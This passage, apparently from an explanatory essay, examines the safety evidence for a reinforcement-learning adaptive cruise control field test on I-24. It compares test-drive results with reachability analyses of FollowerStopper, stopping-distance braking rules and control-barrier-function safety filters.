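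Neither main paper describes how a driver was supposed to override the system. The design suggests that pressing the brake or the cancel button would have ended automatic control, as in any car with cruise control, because the policy worked through the factory ACC. Lowering the speed setting by hand would have been a less dependable override, because the computer could change it again moments later.

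A human driver is also a limited safeguard at short gaps. At 30 m/s, the shortest ACC setting gives a gap of about 36 metres, and a driver who takes one second to react travels 30 metres before braking. If the car ahead brakes hard and the ACC does not respond, the driver loses much of the available room before touching the brake pedal.

Lee et al. and Jang et al. report results on traffic waves, speed and fuel for the test week, but give no figures for collisions, near misses or driver takeovers. The engagement rates for Wednesday and Thursday cannot show how often drivers took over to stay safe. A controller might be off because the driver had braked to avoid a collision, disliked the ride or forgot to switch it on, or because the software had failed.

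The consortium collected data that could fill part of this gap. Each car recorded messages from its internal network, including the state of the ACC, so it should be possible to count how often drivers switched it off. Near misses would be harder to identify from the roadside cameras. When Jang and colleagues calculated the distances between test cars and the traffic behind them, they allowed for errors of up to 10 metres, more than a quarter of the shortest ACC gap at 30 m/s.

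## How the safety claims compare with reachability guarantees

Reachability analysis considers every way the car ahead could behave within stated limits and computes all the states from which a collision could follow, whereas a test drive covers only the traffic the car meets.

### A game between two cars

The calculation treats car-following as a game between two drivers, both bound by fixed limits on braking and acceleration. The driver ahead chooses an acceleration at every moment to cause a collision, and the follower tries to prevent one. The score is the smallest space gap that occurs, and the driver ahead wins if it falls to zero. A state belongs to the safe set if the follower can start there and keep the gap above zero whatever the driver ahead does.

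A computer finds the safe set by working backwards. It marks every state in which the cars touch, then every state from which the car ahead can force contact an instant later, and continues until it finds no new states. The unmarked states are the safe set. In continuous time, this procedure amounts to solving a partial differential equation called a Hamilton-Jacobi equation. The calculation gives the car ahead a slight advantage, because it can respond to the follower's current action but not to future ones.

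Ian Mitchell, Bayen and Claire Tomlin published this formulation in 2005 and checked their program on a collision-avoidance problem with a known answer. They and Meeko Oishi also used the method to analyse the automatic landing of an airliner.

### The FollowerStopper study

*Reachability Analysis for FollowerStopper* (Chou, Gibson and colleagues, 2021) applied the method to the hand-written controller from the ring-track experiment. Bayen is one of the paper's five authors. Nobody had tried FollowerStopper on a real car above 8 m/s, and the group wanted to know whether it was suitable for highway driving.

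FollowerStopper picks a speed by comparing the space gap with three thresholds. Below the first threshold, it commands a stop. Between the first and second, the commanded speed rises from zero to the leader's speed, and between the second and third, it rises to the speed the car would choose on an open road. All three thresholds grow with the square of the closing speed, but none depends on the car's own speed.

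The model has three variables: the space gap, the difference in speed and the follower's own speed. FollowerStopper controls the follower, so the calculation tests whether this particular controller avoids a collision, which is a stricter test than whether some controller could. The group estimated the acceleration limits from sensor data recorded by production cars over more than 1,100 miles. One person drove all of the more than 180 drives, at speeds up to 30 m/s. The group also checked whether the states the driver reached in these recordings lay inside the safe set.

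The analysis at first defined "unsafe" as contact between the cars. Under that definition, every recorded state lay inside the safe set, so in theory the FollowerStopper controller could have taken over from the driver at any recorded moment without a collision.

Simulation then showed that FollowerStopper could follow too closely. Behind a recorded leader, it settled about 5 metres back at low speed and also kept a short gap at high speed, where the human driver had dropped well back. It did this because its thresholds are fixed distances when both vehicles travel at the same speed. At 30 m/s, a gap of 5 metres is a time gap of 0.17 seconds.

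Such a gap could count as safe in the first analysis because the simulated car starts braking the moment its command changes. The team later measured a lag of roughly 0.6 seconds on a real car, a Toyota RAV4. If two cars with equally strong brakes are both travelling at 30 m/s and the follower starts braking 0.6 seconds after the leader, the follower needs a gap of 18 metres to cover the delay.

Chou and colleagues then redefined an unsafe state as one with a time gap below 0.4 seconds, the shortest in the driving data. FollowerStopper failed under this definition, and they redesigned it by adding the distance travelled in 0.4, 1.2 and 1.8 seconds to its three thresholds. At 30 m/s, these distances are 12, 36 and 54 metres. The new version passed. In their introduction, they describe the original as "not safe enough to deploy".

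The same original controller counted as safe in the first analysis and unsafe in the second because the group used a stricter safety criterion there. The value of a safety proof therefore depends on its criterion.

Other work on FollowerStopper supports this. In *Safety and Stability Analysis of FollowerStopper*, Fishbein and Kreienkamp prove that a car running it in a single lane without merges will not crash. Their criterion is a gap of at least 1 metre, and they cap the car's speed according to its braking power and a sensor range of 81 metres. For example, a car that brakes at 3 m/s² can travel at no more than about 22 m/s if it is to stop 1 metre short of a stationary vehicle first detected at 81 metres. Their proof is compatible with the failure under the 0.4-second rule because it uses a different safety criterion. In *Followerstopper Revisited* (2025), Rahul Bhadani, another of the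 2021 authors, returns to the original design, again derives thresholds that ignore the car's own speed, and describes the controller as preventing collisions within the range set by its design parameters.

A proof also depends on its assumed limits. The text of Chou and colleagues' paper gives no figure for the hardest braking they assumed for the lead vehicle, so a reader cannot tell whether the guarantee would hold in an emergency stop. Limits estimated from one person's everyday driving may well be too mild to cover one.

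### "As safe as a human driver"

The redesigned controller's safe set contains all the human driving data. Chou and colleagues conclude from this that the controller is "theoretically as safe as a human driver", which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports.

The result means that, in the model, the controller would keep a time gap of at least 0.4 seconds if it took over in any of the states this driver reached. It does not compare how often the controller and the driver would crash, which would require far more than 1,100 miles of driving.

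The test was also partly circular. The group set the threshold at the shortest time gap in the recordings, so no recorded state could break the rule at the moment of recording. The result still has some value, because the analysis could have found states that led to a violation a few seconds later and found none. But the threshold of 0.4 seconds was this driver's closest approach in over 180 drives, which makes it a poor standard for good driving, and it is shorter than the RAV4's lag.

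People also have abilities that the model leaves out, such as seeing brake lights several cars ahead and noticing when a driver is about to change lanes. But if the world matched the model, a working controller would be guaranteed never to follow too closely, which no person can promise. The group tried the redesign only in simulation and left tests on real vehicles for later.

### The stopping-distance rule

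For simple models, the game can be solved by hand. If the leader can brake at least as hard as the follower, the leader's most dangerous move is to brake fully until it stops. The follower is safe if its stopping distance is no longer than the gap plus the leader's stopping distance.

The hand-written acceleration-based controller that ran on one RAV4 during the MegaVanderTest uses this rule. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* gives the highest safe speed as

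√(2 × own braking limit × [gap − safety distance + leader's speed² ÷ (2 × leader's braking limit)])

The controller computes three accelerations: a safety term to stay within this speed, one to approach the target speed and one that anticipates the lead vehicle's movements. It applies the lowest, so the acceleration never exceeds the safety term, even if a higher value would make the ride smoother.

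The accompanying theorem guarantees safety if the car starts in a safe state, nobody makes an unsafe lane change, and the braking limits assumed for both cars are correct. The leader's limit is the doubtful one because the controller cannot measure the tyres, brakes or load of the vehicle in front.

The sensor is another weak point. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* describes the controller as robust to delays and small measurement errors but not to losing the front sensor's signal, which happened several times during the experiment. When the signal disappeared, the software held the last known gap and speed, then gradually increased the assumed gap so that the car would not keep falling farther behind traffic. Increasing the assumed gap also raises the speed that the rule permits. Because the formula is then using an assumed gap instead of a measured one, it guarantees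 nothing about the real car ahead.

The automation could also switch itself off when a car cut in closely or the car ahead braked very hard, leaving the driver to restore the gap. A guarantee would matter most in these situations, but in practice safety depended on the driver, while a researcher in the passenger seat watched the controller's output.

### The failsafe under hard braking

The same rule gives a worst case for the failsafe, which brakes at no more than 3 m/s² and triggers at a gap of 30 metres when both cars are travelling at 30 m/s. The calculation below, which is not the team's, assumes that the follower brakes at the full 3 m/s² as soon as the leader starts to brake. The follower then needs 150 metres to stop.

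| Leader's braking | Leader's stopping distance | Gap the follower needs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s² | 150 m | 0 m |
| 3.75 m/s² | 120 m | 30 m |
| 5 m/s² | 90 m | 60 m |
| 8 m/s² | 56 m | 94 m |

A 30-metre gap is enough only if the vehicle ahead brakes no harder than 3.75 m/s². An emergency stop on a dry road involves braking at roughly 8 m/s², which would require a gap of about 94 metres.

Even 94 metres can be too short, because at that distance the failsafe does not trigger until the leader has already slowed considerably. If the policy held 30 m/s until the failsafe triggered, the cars would need to start about 164 metres apart. A sensible policy would brake sooner, but the fixed rule does not require it to.

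These figures apply to a rule the team used in simulation. The cars on I-24 had stronger brakes, the stock ACC and a driver. If its brakes were as strong as those of the car ahead, a Rogue following at its shortest ACC gap, about 36 metres at 30 m/s, could start braking up to 1.2 seconds late and still stop in time. But the figures for the simulated rule mean that the failsafe can't be treated as a formal guarantee, even in a simulator with perfect brakes.

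### What a proof of the deployed system would need

Proving the Rogues safe would not require analyzing the neural network. The policy could change only the cruise-control settings, so an analyst could let the adversary choose those too and check whether the car stays safe under the worst possible sequence of settings. If it does, it is safe with any policy.

The difficulty lies in the rest of the car:

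- **The cruise control.** Lee and colleagues note that every make and model turns speeds, gaps and settings into acceleration in its own way. The team's Nissan Leaf formula was good enough for training, but a proof needs firm limits on how far a real Rogue can depart from it.
- **Delays.** The model would have to include the time that the computer takes to press the buttons and the time that the ACC takes to react.
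- **Cut-ins.** A lane change makes the gap jump, which the three-variable model does not allow. With no limit on how close a car may cut in, no controller is safe, so the proof would have to assume one.
- **Sensor faults.** The ACC can lose the car ahead on a bend, and the analysis would need a longest plausible loss.
- **The driver.** Any credit for human braking needs a worst-case reaction time, and a distracted person has no obvious upper limit.

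Each addition also makes the computation harder. A grid with 100 points per variable has a million points for three variables and a trillion for six. Even with these additions, the analysis would leave out the car behind.

Lee and colleagues base their safety case for the deployed controller on the stock ACC's "safety assurances". This is an engineering argument, not a proof that the combined system is safe. It is reasonable because the manufacturer designed the ACC to cope with a driver who chooses poor settings. But a driver doesn't normally change the settings every few seconds, and outsiders can't check how much the manufacturer's assurances cover.

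### Safety filters

Safety filters are a compromise between trusting a trained policy and verifying it. A filter passes the policy's command to the car if the command keeps the car in a safe set, and otherwise substitutes the nearest command that does. Many filters use a control barrier function, whose value is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The filter limits how fast this value can fall as it approaches zero.

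*Towards a Theory of Control Architecture* (2024) gives a cruise-control example in which the gap must be at least 1.8 seconds of travel. A car at 30 m/s, 60 metres behind another at a steady 25 m/s, needs a gap of 54 metres, so its margin is 6 metres. If the filter lets the margin shrink by at most half its value per second, the car must brake at about 1.1 m/s² or more. The filter therefore replaces a command to accelerate with braking at 1.1 m/s², but leaves a command to brake at 2 m/s² unchanged. It changes the policy's command only as much as the limit requires, whereas the failsafe applies either fully or not at all.

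The same work describes a filter on a full-size truck whose cruise controller led to a collision when run without it. The experiments in *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (2022) also used a real heavy truck, but fed it a recording of a lead vehicle braking hard, so a failure would not necessarily have caused damage. Lee and colleagues cite a trial in which members of their own consortium tested a barrier function in live multi-lane traffic.

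In *Safety Filtering for Reinforcement Learning-based Adaptive Cruise Control* (2023), Hailemichael, Ayalew and colleagues study the problem closest to the one in Nashville. They trained a fuel-saving cruise controller for a simulated truck of 5 to 10 tons and filtered its commands from the start of training. They argue that penalties in the reward encourage safe behaviour but do not guarantee it. Their comparison controller, trained with penalties alone, learned to avoid collisions only after enough training. The early Berkeley controllers had the same weakness and crashed in simulation despite penalties on the gap to the vehicle ahead.

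Hailemichael and colleagues also account for the truck's limited braking. A standard barrier function assumes unlimited braking, so the filter can command more than the truck can deliver. They simulate an extreme case, with the heaviest load, a steep descent, top speed and a leader braking as hard as it can, and adjust the filter until the trucks stay apart. A similar check would have been useful for the Berkeley failsafe, which was tuned for a reasonable gap at 30 m/s.

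Their filter requires the leader's deceleration. *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (2026) replaces this value with a bound estimated from data, so its guarantee is probabilistic. The simulated car can brake at up to 0.3 g (2.9 m/s²), almost exactly the Berkeley limit. The filter never needed full braking in any of the simulated trials, so they did not test what happens when the leader brakes harder than the follower can, which is the case where the failsafe breaks down.

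Computation speed is less of an obstacle. Xu, Che and Alrifaee (2025), in *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning*, ran their filter up to 40 times a second in simulation, and the Nashville policy issued ten commands a second. The filter uses control barrier functions, which they consider easier to compute than reachable sets. It keeps cars within the edges of the road but does not handle following distance.

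A filter can also work against the experiment's goal of smoothing traffic. Zhao, Molnar and Yu (2024), in *Leveraging Cooperative Connected Automated Vehicles for Mixed Traffic Safety*, point out that when the car ahead slows, gentler braking makes traffic smoother but a collision more likely. They design filters that protect both the automated cars and the human-driven cars between two automated ones. They find that an automated car can better protect a car behind it if that car transmits its position and speed, but ordinary commuters' cars on I-24 transmitted nothing to the test cars.

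The team could not have put such a filter on the Rogues because it could not read the distance to the vehicle ahead or control the brakes on those cars. The stock ACC already served a similar purpose, but it had no published safe set.

### How much proof a supervised test needs

The best argument for the team's approach is that the test lasted only five days, with a trained driver in every car, and that the ACC had a record with ordinary customers. That record is evidence about the actual machine, whereas a proof concerns a model of it. The first FollowerStopper analysis shows the risk of relying on a model, since a controller that would follow 5 metres behind another car on a freeway passed it. A proof about gaps and speeds would also have missed the faults that the team logged during the week, such as the 59 mph default or the cars that registered the wrong direction of travel. Test drives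 and a staged rollout were better suited to finding those.

Formal guarantees matter more as more cars use a system and their drivers pay less attention. A test with 100 cars driving two hours a day for three days covers 600 hours. If a dangerous fault occurs once in 100,000 hours, the chance of seeing it in the test is about 0.6%. If a million cars used the same system for an hour a day, the fault would occur about ten times a day, and many of the drivers would have stopped paying attention. Testing cannot easily find faults that rare, but a worst-case analysis can find them if its model includes them.

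Some of this analysis also takes little work. The braking calculation for the failsafe takes a few lines, and the FollowerStopper study found a design flaw before anyone had to discover it at freeway speed. The team's layers of protection were a defensible substitute for a proof during a supervised week on I-24, but they would not be for a product that ordinary drivers leave running. Such a product would still need a firm limit on how the ACC behaves under rapidly changing settings, which Nissan is better placed than Berkeley to supply.
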